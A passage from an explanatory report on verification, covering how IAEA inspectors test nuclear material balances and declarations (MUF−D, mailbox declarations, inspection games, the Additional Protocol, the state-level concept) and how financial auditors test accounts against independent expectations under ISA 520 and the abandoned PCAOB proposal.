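If the sampled cans contain on average 0.04 kg less than the amounts on their labels, *D* for the store is 200 × 0.04, or 8 kg. To get the *D* statistic for a whole plant, inspectors add the results for the opening inventory and receipts and subtract those for shipments and the closing inventory, as in the MUF formula. A *D* too far from zero for measurement error to explain suggests that the operator's figures are false or that one side's instruments are faulty.

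Inspectors can then subtract *D* from the MUF. The IAEA manual shows why with the example of a plant that starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800. The plant should have 700 left, but someone has removed 100, leaving 600. The example ignores measurement error and assumes that inspectors check everything.

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
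| A false closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20 and closing stock by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

If the operator records a closing stock of 700, the MUF is 1,000 + 500 − 800 − 700, which is zero. The inspectors find only 600. The difference of 100 makes *D* −100, because closing stock is subtracted in the balance. MUF − *D* is therefore 0 − (−100), or 100, the amount missing. In effect, the inspectors have recalculated the balance with their own measurements.

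An operator might hide half the loss in the MUF and half in false records, so that neither looks unusual. The full loss still appears in MUF − *D*. The manual recommends testing this figure rather than *D* and MUF separately because it gives a better chance of detecting a loss. It can also be more precise than either figure alone, since many of the operator's measurement errors appear in both MUF and *D* and cancel in the subtraction. At a model uranium fuel plant in the manual, the standard deviation was 212 kg for MUF (its sigma MUF), 293 kg for *D* and 202 kg for MUF − *D*.

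The method works only for material that inspectors can measure. Where they have measured nothing in a group, they use the operator's figure, so any falsehood in it remains. The IAEA is wary of entries such as waste and corrections to earlier records, which it calls "MUF tuners" because an operator can use them to adjust the MUF to any value. *D* also doesn't reveal errors that the operator and inspectors share. If both sample powder with the same faulty tool, their figures may agree and both be wrong.

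False records also make *D* less predictable. Suppose ten of the 200 cans are empty and inspectors measure 42. Each empty can in the sample adds about 3.8 kg to *D*, so the estimated loss would be 3.8 kg if the sample included one empty can and 15.2 kg if it included four, when the true loss is 8 kg. Finding an empty can would expose the theft anyway, but smaller falsifications cause the same kind of scatter without being obvious individually. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows that inspectors who leave out this extra scatter can greatly overestimate their chance of detecting a loss.

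Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, tested the approach on model plants that make low enriched uranium fuel and handle 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of uranium a year. Inspectors wanted a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 2.5 tonnes, which contained one significant quantity of uranium-235. Tests based on MUF − *D* usually fell short of that target unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. At the largest plant, sigma MUF alone was about 1.8 tonnes.

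How well inspectors could detect false figures depended on when they measured the uranium. Fuel plants press uranium powder into pellets, then seal the pellets in the rods that make up each assembly. Reardon and colleagues assumed measurement errors of about 0.1 per cent for loose pellets, 0.5 per cent for rods and 1 per cent for finished assemblies. Once the pellets were inside the rods, inspectors probably could not detect small falsifications without further measures, such as cameras. They also needed to choose pellets at random, or nearly so, which is difficult if they visit only occasionally and the plant makes pellets every day.

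### Declaring before the inspection

An operator that knows when inspectors will come can keep honest records for that day and false ones for the rest of the month. It might also borrow uranium from another plant and return it after the visit, so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent this, but that takes many inspectors.

It can instead ask the operator for mailbox declarations. The operator sends details of its work to a secure electronic mailbox in nearly real time, before it knows which entries inspectors will check. A fuel plant might report each day what it has received, what is in process, what it has finished and what it has shipped. Inspectors then arrive on a randomly chosen date with little notice and compare the plant with the latest entries. If the operator has understated the pellets it made that morning, it has little time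 to correct the record or hide the difference. (Researchers have proposed a similar check for AI developers, in which inspectors would re-run randomly chosen pieces of declared work.)

Random inspection dates would not be enough without the mailbox, because the operator could wait until it heard about a visit and then declare whatever the inspectors were about to find.

The sampling formula also works for choosing how many days to inspect. Suppose a plant works 250 days a year and enters false figures on 50 of them. If a visit always exposes a false entry made that day, inspectors need 12 random visits a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the operator enters false figures on only five days, they need 93. But the operator then has to hide much more material each time, which gives inspectors a better chance of noticing the loss in other ways.

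The IAEA's standard agreement normally requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's elsewhere. It also lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, as long as it chooses them at random.

### Making honesty the operator's best choice

Inspectors can't watch every plant all the time, but they may not need to if the risk of getting caught leaves operators better off obeying the rules. In *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty combine statistics with game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties whose interests may conflict, to work out how inspectors should verify declared information to give operators that incentive.

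A simple version of the game has two possible gains and losses. An operator that cheats and escapes gains *g*, one that gets caught loses *c*, and one that stays honest gains and loses nothing. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, the cheat can expect (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*. This is less than zero when:

**p > g / (g + c)**

If the penalty *c* is four times the gain *g*, inspectors can deter cheating with a detection probability *p* just above 20 per cent. If the penalty only equals the gain, they need more than 50 per cent. False alarms raise these thresholds because honest operators lose from them too. If an honest operator faces a false alarm with probability *a* and loses *e* from each one, its expected loss is *ae*, and inspectors need *p* to be greater than (*g* + *ae*) / (*g* + *c*).

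Inspections cost money, so inspectors who were sure that the operator was honest would have no reason to visit. But if they stopped visiting, the operator would have no reason to stay honest. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the usual game-theoretic solution is for both to act unpredictably, which means that the operator cheats some of the time.

Inspectors can escape this by committing to a plan and announcing how often they will inspect and what will trigger an investigation, while keeping the dates secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. An operator that believes the inspectors can work out that cheating is not worthwhile. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to repeated inspections that can produce false alarms, and finds that under reasonable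 assumptions the operator would choose to obey the rules.

The timing of inspections also matters, because inspectors may need to detect cheating before the state can use the material. *Timely inspection and deterrence* treats this as a game with a critical time, the longest that cheating can continue before detection comes too late. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect cheating within one month. If inspectors came exactly every 60 days, an operator could start cheating the day after a visit and have nearly two months before the next one. If they instead had a 1 in 60 chance of coming on any given day, they would make the same number of visits on average but have about a 40 per cent chance of arriving within any 30 days. In this simple game, if each visit reliably exposed the cheating, that chance would deter an operator whose penalty for being caught was more than one and a half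 times its gain from cheating undetected.

The main weakness of this approach is that nobody knows *g* or *c* for a real government. A state that thinks its survival depends on a bomb may value one enormously, and may expect other countries to do little if inspectors catch it. The formula can show which assumptions a deterrence plan depends on, but inspectors can't measure a government's motives.

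Inspectors don't need those values to choose a sample. The IAEA manual sets up a smaller game in which the operator falsifies whichever items give it the best chance of avoiding detection, and the inspectors try to keep that chance as low as possible. For a uranium plant with 12,000 containers of incoming material, this method gives a sample of 479. The simple formula gives 470, which is close enough that inspectors can use the formula without solving the game.

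### Access to plants with secrets

Unannounced visits are a particular problem at centrifuge enrichment plants. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so operators connect many into a cascade. The equipment's design is a trade secret and could help another state make material for a bomb. But inspectors need to see the cascades, because an operator could rearrange them to enrich uranium to a higher level than it has declared.

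For plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, the IAEA uses limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the cascade area at short notice a limited number of times, depending on the plant's design and operation. Inside, they can look at the equipment, measure radiation, take samples, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, and check or attach seals. They combine these visits with inspections outside the cascade area to detect in time the diversion of one significant quantity of uranium, including uranium enriched above the declared level.

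An inspector can detect a false declaration of the enrichment level by testing a sample of the gas or a trace of uranium on a pipe, without learning how the rotor inside each centrifuge works. The operator gives up some secrecy, but much less than if inspectors could study the centrifuges whenever they liked.

The Additional Protocol offers a more flexible arrangement, called managed access, for visits to a wider range of places. A state can ask for it for safety or security, or to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. A company might cover a machine, switch off computer screens or lead inspectors along an agreed route. The state can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need such limits.

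These limits must still let inspectors do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". If the IAEA has a question about a workshop, for example, the state may hide the design of a machine there, but it must let inspectors find out whether the workshop has handled undeclared uranium. If the state cannot provide access to some locations, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the question another way, perhaps by letting inspectors take samples next door.

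The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another inspection can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. That gives a company time to put away drawings and cover equipment, but very little time to dismantle an undeclared production line.

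## Checking whether a state has declared everything

Material balances and random samples test the list a state gives inspectors, but they reveal very little about what the state left off it, as the IAEA learned in Iraq in 1991.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly building calutrons, machines that separate uranium-235 with powerful magnets, and developing centrifuges. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The programme became known only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

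Better accounting would not have exposed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. All the declared fuel was present, so inspectors would have reached the same conclusion with a more precise instrument or a larger sample. They still needed to monitor the fuel, because after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash plan to extract the uranium from it for a bomb, though the war cut the plan short. Inspectors had to keep checking whether declarations were correct and also find a way to check whether they were complete.

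The IAEA always had the legal right to check whether a state has declared everything, according to its report *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), because the standard agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, not just the material a state lists. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, reaffirmed that right in the early 1990s and said in 1995 that safeguards should verify both the correctness and completeness of states' declarations.

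By then, agency staff were working on a set of new measures called Programme 93+2. The agency could introduce some of these under its existing powers, including wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material and using satellite images. Others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could sign.

### Reconstructing South Africa's past production

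A state that is willing to declare everything may still find it hard to prove that it has. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It sent the IAEA its initial report that October, but did not publicly admit until March 1993 that it had built the bombs.

Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium that South Africa showed them, but they could not tell whether they had seen all of it, because the agency had not monitored the enrichment plant that made it. The plant, at Valindaba near Pretoria, had closed in 1990, so the inspectors had to work out from its old operating records how much it could have produced.

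The calculation tracks uranium-235, and a small error in the records can greatly change the expected stock. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, or 711 kg. It discharged 99.6 tonnes of depleted uranium, called tails. If the tails contain the recorded 0.40 per cent uranium-235, they hold 398 kg, and the other 313 kg should be in the enriched product. If the true average was 0.35 per cent, the tails hold only 349 kg, and the product should contain 362 kg. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails therefore shifts the expected stock by about 50 kg, or two significant quantities.

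South Africa's records at first appeared to leave some uranium-235 unaccounted for. After more measurements and a closer study of how the plant had run, the IAEA reported in 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. Records that old probably could not have supported a firmer conclusion. The inspectors got that far because South Africa opened its records and let them visit places it had not formally declared, whereas Iraq had tried to hide its programme. In North Korea in 1992, a similar reconstruction did not match the state's declaration.

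### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state mainly reports its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The Additional Protocol also requires a state to declare, among other things:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site, including what it is for
- the manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as the spinning tubes inside centrifuges
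- uranium mines and plants that concentrate the ore
- exports of listed equipment and materials
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The state updates most of it every year and reports exports every three months.

More entries in a declaration give inspectors more chances to find a contradiction. Suppose a state has no nuclear material in a laboratory. Its basic agreement may give it no reason to mention the laboratory, but the protocol requires it to declare any enrichment research it funds there. If inspectors find a scientific paper about enrichment experiments at the laboratory, they can check it against the declaration.

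IAEA guidelines ask a state with nothing to report under a heading to write "nothing to declare" instead of leaving the line blank. A blank is ambiguous, since the official may have forgotten the question or may still be waiting for an answer from another ministry. Inspectors can test a statement of "nothing to declare", and if it is false, the state will find it harder to explain the omission as an oversight.

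The wider duty to declare can reveal activities that a government had not reported. In August 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The amount was far too small for a bomb, but South Korea should have reported the experiments when they happened.

A government intent on cheating can falsely claim that it has nothing to declare, so inspectors need information that does not come from the state.

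### Evidence from other sources

Most of the information the agency uses still comes from states and from its own inspections. The IAEA estimated in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it received about 700,000 entries in accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year. Staff can check many of these against each other. If one country reports shipping ten tonnes of uranium to another, the second country's books should show ten tonnes arriving. If two countries do research together, both should declare it.

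A less obvious check uses the IAEA's separate database of radiotherapy centres around the world. Some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding. If the database lists such machines in a country that reports no depleted uranium, the state has probably forgotten to declare the shielding. The omission would not suggest a nuclear weapons programme, but the declaration is incomplete and the agency can ask the state to correct it.

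Trade data can point to more serious omissions. Governments voluntarily tell the agency when they or their companies refuse to sell nuclear equipment, and in 2014 it was receiving around 150 such reports a year. An order for a special steel used in centrifuges would be odd in a country that says it does no enrichment, but it would not prove undeclared enrichment, because aircraft and rocket makers use the same steel.

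Commercial satellite images can show a new building, a power line that seems too large for a declared workshop, or steam from the cooling system of a reactor that is supposed to be shut. They seldom show what is happening indoors. The agency acquired more than 2,800 such images in 2025, Xinhua reports, and collected nearly 1,000 samples. (Researchers have suggested looking for undeclared AI data centres in a similar way.)

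Scientists also like to publish their results, which can reveal work their government hasn't declared. In 2004, the IAEA asked Egypt about experiments it had learned of only from papers by current and former staff of the country's atomic energy authority. Egypt acknowledged that it had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium without reporting them, and blamed a misunderstanding about what it had to report.

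Environmental samples often give the most specific evidence. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes, the different forms of each element. According to the IAEA, analysts can use computer models to check whether the particles match the processes a state has declared. Before asking the state about a mismatch, the analysts check for mislabelled samples, laboratory errors and contamination from elsewhere.

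None of this produces a figure like sigma MUF, and nobody knows how many hidden laboratories a given number of satellite images should reveal. For declared plants, the agency can aim for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a given loss, but in 2014 it acknowledged that it could describe the effort needed to find undeclared activities only in more general terms.

### Planning inspections for a whole state

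Until the 1990s, the type of plant largely determined how often inspectors came and what they did there. From the late 1980s, they followed a rulebook, the safeguards criteria, based on the assumption that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb. Two countries with the same kind of reactor got much the same inspections, even if only one of them had laboratories that could extract plutonium from its fuel.

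The IAEA now tries to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. For every state with a safeguards agreement, a group of agency staff carries out a year-round state evaluation. The group collects the state's declarations, inspection results and outside information, and checks whether these are consistent with one another.

Under comprehensive agreements, the group also carries out an acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a bomb and breaks each one into steps. In the IAEA's example, a country that has only a nuclear reactor could remove used fuel and extract plutonium from it in a secret plant. The group does not judge, as part of this analysis, whether the state wants to do any of this.

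According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff now sort paths into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. They use standard times for a model secret plant, so that two groups assessing similar countries should get similar answers. Quicker paths and those with more sensitive material get more attention.

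For each step on a path, the group sets a technical objective, such as detecting the removal of used fuel from a reactor. It identifies inspections or other measures, preferably more than one, that could meet the objective, and puts those it intends to use in an annual plan. One visit can serve several objectives. If inspectors find something odd partway through the year, the group can change the rest of the plan.

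Six factors may influence this work, and the agency describes the list as exhaustive.

| State-specific factor | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| The type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion already drawn | Which measures inspectors may use, and whether they must cover every path each year |
| The state's fuel cycle and technical abilities | Which paths are plausible and which deserve priority |
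| The abilities of the national or regional accounting authority | Whether the agency can inspect jointly with it or use its data |
| Whether certain measures are practical there | The use of remote cameras, unannounced visits or mailbox declarations |
| Cooperation between the state and the agency | How often inspectors visit and how much they check, given late reports, refused visas or slow answers |
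| The agency's experience in the state | Adjustments for power cuts, poor security or unresolved anomalies, for example |

### Working through one path

The IAEA (2014) describes a state with a research reactor and a conversion plant, which turns uranium into the chemical forms needed for later stages. The state could take uranium from the plant and shape it into targets in a secret workshop. It could then put the targets in the reactor, where neutrons would turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret laboratory.

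To estimate roughly what inspectors might see, suppose the reactor produces 10 megawatts of heat. A reactor can make at most about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so this one could make at most about 3 kg in 300 days at full power. Making one significant quantity, 8 kg, would take nearly three years, which rules out the shortest group of paths. If each kilogram of uranium in the targets yields 1 gram of plutonium, the state would have to remove about 3 tonnes of uranium from the conversion plant each year.

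| Step | What the state has declared | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 3 tonnes of uranium a year | All the uranium is in stock or has gone to a customer | A shortfall in the material balance, or drums that weigh less than their labels say |
| Shape it into targets | There is no such workshop | Uranium particles on machine tools in an ordinary factory |
| Irradiate the targets | The reactor runs for 100 days a year | A power monitor that records 300 days, or camera images of unlisted objects entering the reactor |
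| Extract the plutonium | "Nothing to declare" about reprocessing | Plutonium particles in a laboratory, or a refused order for remote-handling equipment |

The chance of noticing the missing uranium is lower at a larger conversion plant. If sigma MUF is 0.3 per cent of annual throughput and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, a plant that handles 300 tonnes a year has a sigma MUF of 0.9 tonnes, and its annual balance has about a 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm. At a plant that handles 1,000 tonnes, sigma MUF is 3 tonnes and the chance is only 26 per cent.

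The reactor may be easier to check. Running it for 200 extra days each year would use roughly 2.5 kg more of the uranium-235 in its own fuel. If the state buys that fuel abroad, the supplier's export reports should show the larger orders. But if the state had declared 300 days of operation, the power record would look normal, and inspectors would have to rely more on cameras and checking what was in and around the core.

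The secret workshop and laboratory are much harder to find, because inspectors have no list to start from and may not know which town to search. But they do not have to detect every step. If each of the four steps has an independent 44 per cent chance of detection, inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since a state that hides its laboratory well will probably hide its workshop well too.

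The IAEA's current procedure uses the same idea, though not necessarily these figures. It sets a coverage goal for the whole path and then performance targets for detecting its steps. A shortfall at the conversion plant would lead inspectors to measure again and ask questions. If they had also found uranium particles in a nearby factory, an innocent explanation would have to account for both the shortfall and the particles.

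### The broader conclusion

Every year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state where it can do enough work to support one. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, it can conclude at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state has both, the IAEA may draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the state stayed in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities anywhere on its territory. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in 1999 and must reconfirm it for each state every year.

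The broader conclusion depends heavily on how good the search was. Suppose 2 in 100 states with a certain record had a secret programme, and the agency's methods would detect half of such programmes. If the agency searched one of these states and found nothing, the chance that the state had a programme would fall only to about 1 in 100. If the methods would detect nine in ten programmes, the chance would fall to about 1 in 500. Nobody knows the real figures, so the conclusion is a judgement that the search was thorough enough.

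For a state without the broader conclusion, the annual plan has to address every technical objective on every plausible path. Once the state has the conclusion, inspectors can cover only some of the paths each year and generally need to do less work at declared plants.

The IAEA drew the conclusion for 75 states for 2025, the same number as in 2024, when Morocco received it for the first time. A state can fail to get the conclusion through no fault of its own. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because, according to the European Union, conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

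The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that still have the original small quantities protocol in force, because it has no declared baseline for them. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual requirements. Under the original version, a state does not even have to send an initial report, and inspectors cannot check whether its holdings really are small. The Board agreed a stricter text in 2005, but the IAEA reports that 13 states still had the old one in force in June 2025.

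### The dispute over objectivity

Russia led a group of governments that distrusted the state-level concept, and Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared some of its concerns. The critics worried that once inspectors stopped applying the same rules to every plant of a given type, staff could treat some countries more gently than others for political reasons. For example, staff could describe a friendly state as cooperative and an unfriendly one as evasive, and send more inspectors to the unfriendly one. In 2012 the General Conference, where all the agency's member states meet, asked for a report explaining the concept.

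They also objected to the use of intelligence. A government may give the IAEA secret information about a rival, and the rival may have no way of examining the evidence or finding out who supplied it. Such information can be badly wrong. In March 2003, shortly before the US-led invasion of Iraq, the agency told the Security Council that documents it had received from the United States, describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were forgeries. The case gives the critics good reason for suspicion, but it also shows that the agency could examine a powerful member's evidence and reject it.

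The agency's staff, called the Secretariat, gave its first full answer in 2013. It wrote that the six factors were objective and excluded political considerations, and that it would not use them to grade states. It also promised to base its findings on its own work. This did not satisfy everyone, and the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 before publishing a much longer explanation that August.

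On bias, the IAEA said that several people evaluate each state together, using set procedures, and that managers and a committee review their reports. It said it would consult each state about the approach to that state, especially inspections on its territory, and that staff would judge cooperation by facts such as whether a report came on time or an inspector got a visa. The agency also denied taking on new legal powers or planning to move inspection effort from one group of states to another.

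Some of these answers are stronger than others. It is easy to establish whether a state issued a visa, but the state and the agency may disagree about its "responsiveness" to a question. The full approach for each state is also an internal document, so other governments cannot easily check that staff treated two countries alike. But the old rules were less neutral than they looked, because they concentrated inspections where there was most declared material. An open country with a large nuclear industry could face far more inspections than a country with a small declared programme and a hidden one.

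On intelligence, the IAEA replied that third-party information was a very small part of what it used, that staff checked it before acting on it, and that some had proved credible and some had not. It also said it would always approach the state concerned first. The small share is not very reassuring by itself, because one tip from a foreign government might reveal a site that the state left out of hundreds of thousands of accounting entries. The checking matters more, and it works best when a tip leads to something inspectors can test themselves. If a rival reports a secret laboratory and swipes from it contain plutonium, the rival's motives matter much less.

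In a project that ran from 2019 to 2023, the agency standardised how its staff assess a state's technical abilities and set detection targets. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, helped define the standard times for a secret plant. The Russian experts' involvement doesn't mean that their government had dropped its objections. The agency also consulted 25 members of the Board about the revised procedure.

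In 2014 the IAEA had tailor-made approaches for 53 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. By the end of June 2025, it had written or updated approaches for 45 states under the revised procedure, up from 30 at the end of 2023. The agency reports that the expected number of visits and other field checks stayed the same or fell for almost all of these states and rose slightly for a few.

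All 45 states also have the broader conclusion, so this experience comes from countries where the agency had already found no sign of undeclared work. Staff are still adapting the procedure for states without the conclusion, where a judgement about cooperation or an intelligence report is more likely to be disputed.

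## How financial auditors form an expectation and test accounts against it

Nuclear inspectors can test their instruments, so they can calculate how far a material balance should differ from zero when nothing has been diverted. Financial auditors have no instrument that measures a company's profit, which depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Two honest accountants could reach different figures. Auditors therefore start by considering how large an error would change the decisions of people who read the accounts.

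### How large an error matters

An error is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Materiality resembles the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, since both depend on how much harm a missed error or diversion could do. But the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg in every country, whereas materiality varies from company to company. Auditors of a profitable business often start from about 5 per cent of its profit before tax. If a company earns 60 million before tax, its auditor might treat errors totalling 3 million or more as material.

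The auditor can't apply that limit to each account separately, because smaller errors can add up. Two overstatements of 1.8 million would each fall below the 3 million limit but together exceed it. US auditors therefore set a lower limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement. International standards use performance materiality for much the same purpose. For the company's interest costs, the auditor might set the limit at 2 million.

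A small error, such as one of 0.5 million, can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit, earns the directors a bonus or hides that the company has broken the terms of a loan.

### How much risk the auditor accepts

Auditors decide how much testing to do with the help of the audit risk model:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks, such as a second signature on payments, fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can assess the first two risks but directly controls only detection risk.

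Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. If the company's checks turn out to be worthless, control risk rises to 100 per cent, and the auditor has to halve detection risk to 6.25 per cent by testing more.

The 5 per cent is the chance, before the audit, that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor misses it. In the first example, 40 of every 100 such companies have a material error at the start of the audit. The auditor catches 35 of them, so 65 companies pass, including 5 with a material error. A company that passes therefore has a 1 in 13 chance of having a material error, or about 7.7 per cent.

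In practice, auditors usually rate the risks as high or low because they have no good way to measure them. The model still gives them a reason to concentrate on the accounts most likely to be wrong. Unlike the IAEA staff who analyse how a state could obtain material for a bomb, auditors must also consider motive, such as pressure on managers to meet a profit target.

### Predicting one figure

Auditors can check individual entries against invoices and bank records, which they call tests of details. They can also estimate what a total should be and compare it with the company's figure, which is called a substantive analytical procedure. The main international rules for this second method are in *International Standard on Auditing 520 Analytical Procedures* (ISA 520), which applies to financial years beginning since December 2009.

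The auditor first needs a plausible and predictable relationship between figures. Interest and debt are a good candidate because a company pays interest at an agreed rate on a known debt. If average debt over the year was 400 million and the rate was 5 per cent, the company should have paid 20 million in interest.

That expectation is only as reliable as the interest rate and debt balance used to calculate it. The auditor can find the rate in the loan agreement and ask the lender to confirm the balance. Under ISA 520, auditors have to consider where their data came from and who controlled its preparation, and information from outside the company may be more reliable. They also have to be careful with budgets, which may show what managers hoped for rather than what they expected.

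The auditor then decides how large a difference to accept without investigating. Here the threshold is 1 million, half the tolerable misstatement. The company's books show interest of 21.8 million, which is 1.8 million above the expected figure, so the auditor has to investigate. With a threshold of 2 million, the auditor would have accepted the difference.

A threshold is useful only if the expectation is precise enough. An error of 20 million in average debt changes expected interest by 1 million, as does an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the rate. If the auditor's estimate is typically off by 0.5 million, the difference will exceed the threshold about 5 per cent of the time when the accounts are correct, and the auditor will catch a misstatement of 1.5 million about 84 per cent of the time. If the estimate is typically off by 1 million, false alarms rise to 32 per cent and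 the chance of catching the same misstatement falls to about 70 per cent. Auditors seldom calculate these probabilities. Under ISA 520, they judge whether the expectation is precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, and accept only smaller differences where the risk is higher.

Suppose the finance director says that the company borrowed another 54 million in March and repaid it in November. The auditor had averaged the debt at the start and end of the year, so the calculation missed this loan. Eight months' interest on 54 million at 5 per cent is exactly 1.8 million, but ISA 520 still requires the auditor to obtain evidence for the explanation, such as the loan agreement and bank statements showing the money arriving and leaving. If the evidence is inadequate, the auditor has to do other tests.

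The difference could also mean that a debt is missing from the accounts. At 5 per cent, an extra 1.8 million of interest corresponds to an average debt of 36 million over the year. If the company recorded the interest but left the loan off its list of debts, an auditor who confirmed only the listed loans would not find it.

Some accounts are much harder to predict than interest. ISA 520 and a comment letter from the Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents US public company auditors, give examples that range from near-exact calculations to rough comparisons.

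| Account | What the auditor can use to predict it | How good the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Debt and the contractual rate | Very good if the debt is known throughout the year |
| Sales commissions | Sales and a flat commission rate | Very good, provided the sales are real |
| Payroll | Number of employees and fixed rates of pay | Good |
| Revenue | Typical profit margins | Weaker, but useful alongside other evidence |
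| Research or advertising | Last year's spending | Often poor, because managers can change it at will |

Auditors can often improve a prediction by breaking it into parts. A chain of shops might have steady total sales while one branch reports twice the sales expected for its size and staff. A separate estimate for each branch would reveal the discrepancy.

When auditors see a significant risk and don't rely on the company's controls, international rules require some tests of details, however accurate the auditors' prediction is. The Center for Audit Quality opposes a similar restriction in the United States, arguing that better data may soon make some analytical procedures precise enough to replace tests of details. That is plausible for interest, but much less so for fraudulent sales, because an executive who invents sales can also invent the commissions that normally go with them.

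### Circular auditing and the abandoned US proposal

An auditor can make almost any figure look right by using that figure to build the expectation. In the interest example, the auditor might divide the recorded 21.8 million by the 400 million debt to get an "effective rate" of 5.45 per cent. Multiplying the debt by this rate gives an expected interest of 21.8 million, which matches the books. The same calculation would also have matched the books if the company had recorded 30 million.

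In June 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, proposed an explicit ban on this practice, known as circular auditing. The draft standard, AS 2305, barred auditors from basing their expectation on the company's own amount or on information derived from it, according to the PCAOB's summary. It also set out more clearly when and how auditors had to evaluate a difference. The PCAOB (2024) said its oversight staff had seen auditors use expectations too imprecise to reveal a misstatement.

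The Center for Audit Quality supported the ban but worried that auditors might read it as forbidding all company data. It considered some uses legitimate, such as predicting interest from debt that the lender has confirmed, or predicting payroll by multiplying last year's audited cost per employee by this year's number of employees. These expectations aren't circular because they don't come from the figure under test. But the payroll test would not detect twenty imaginary employees whom managers had put on the payroll in both years, because the cost per employee and the headcount would still agree with the books.

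The auditors objected more strongly to a rule that the threshold could never exceed tolerable misstatement. They argued that a higher threshold can be reasonable when other tests cover the same account, or when the auditor has divided the account into many parts. The first argument has some merit, because a second test may catch what the analytical procedure misses. But if the auditor relies on the procedure alone, a higher threshold would allow an error the auditor has already decided is too large. Dividing the account makes the problem worse unless the thresholds allow for how errors could add up across the parts.

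The PCAOB never adopted the proposal. In December 2025, its rulemaking file, PCAOB's *Docket 056* (2024), contained only the original draft. In May 2026, the regulator's new leaders dropped nearly all pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). By November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed AS 2305 under neither standard-setting nor research. The existing version, which dates from 1989 and lacks the explicit ban, remains in force.

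International rules may move further than the American ones. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed a revised ISA 520. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper by Australia's standard-setter, the threshold could not exceed performance materiality. This is close to the limit that US auditors had opposed. Auditors would also have to investigate every difference above the threshold to decide whether a misstatement exists. IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the end of 2027 as the target for the final text, which would take effect at least 18 months after approval.

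### Screening for unusual figures

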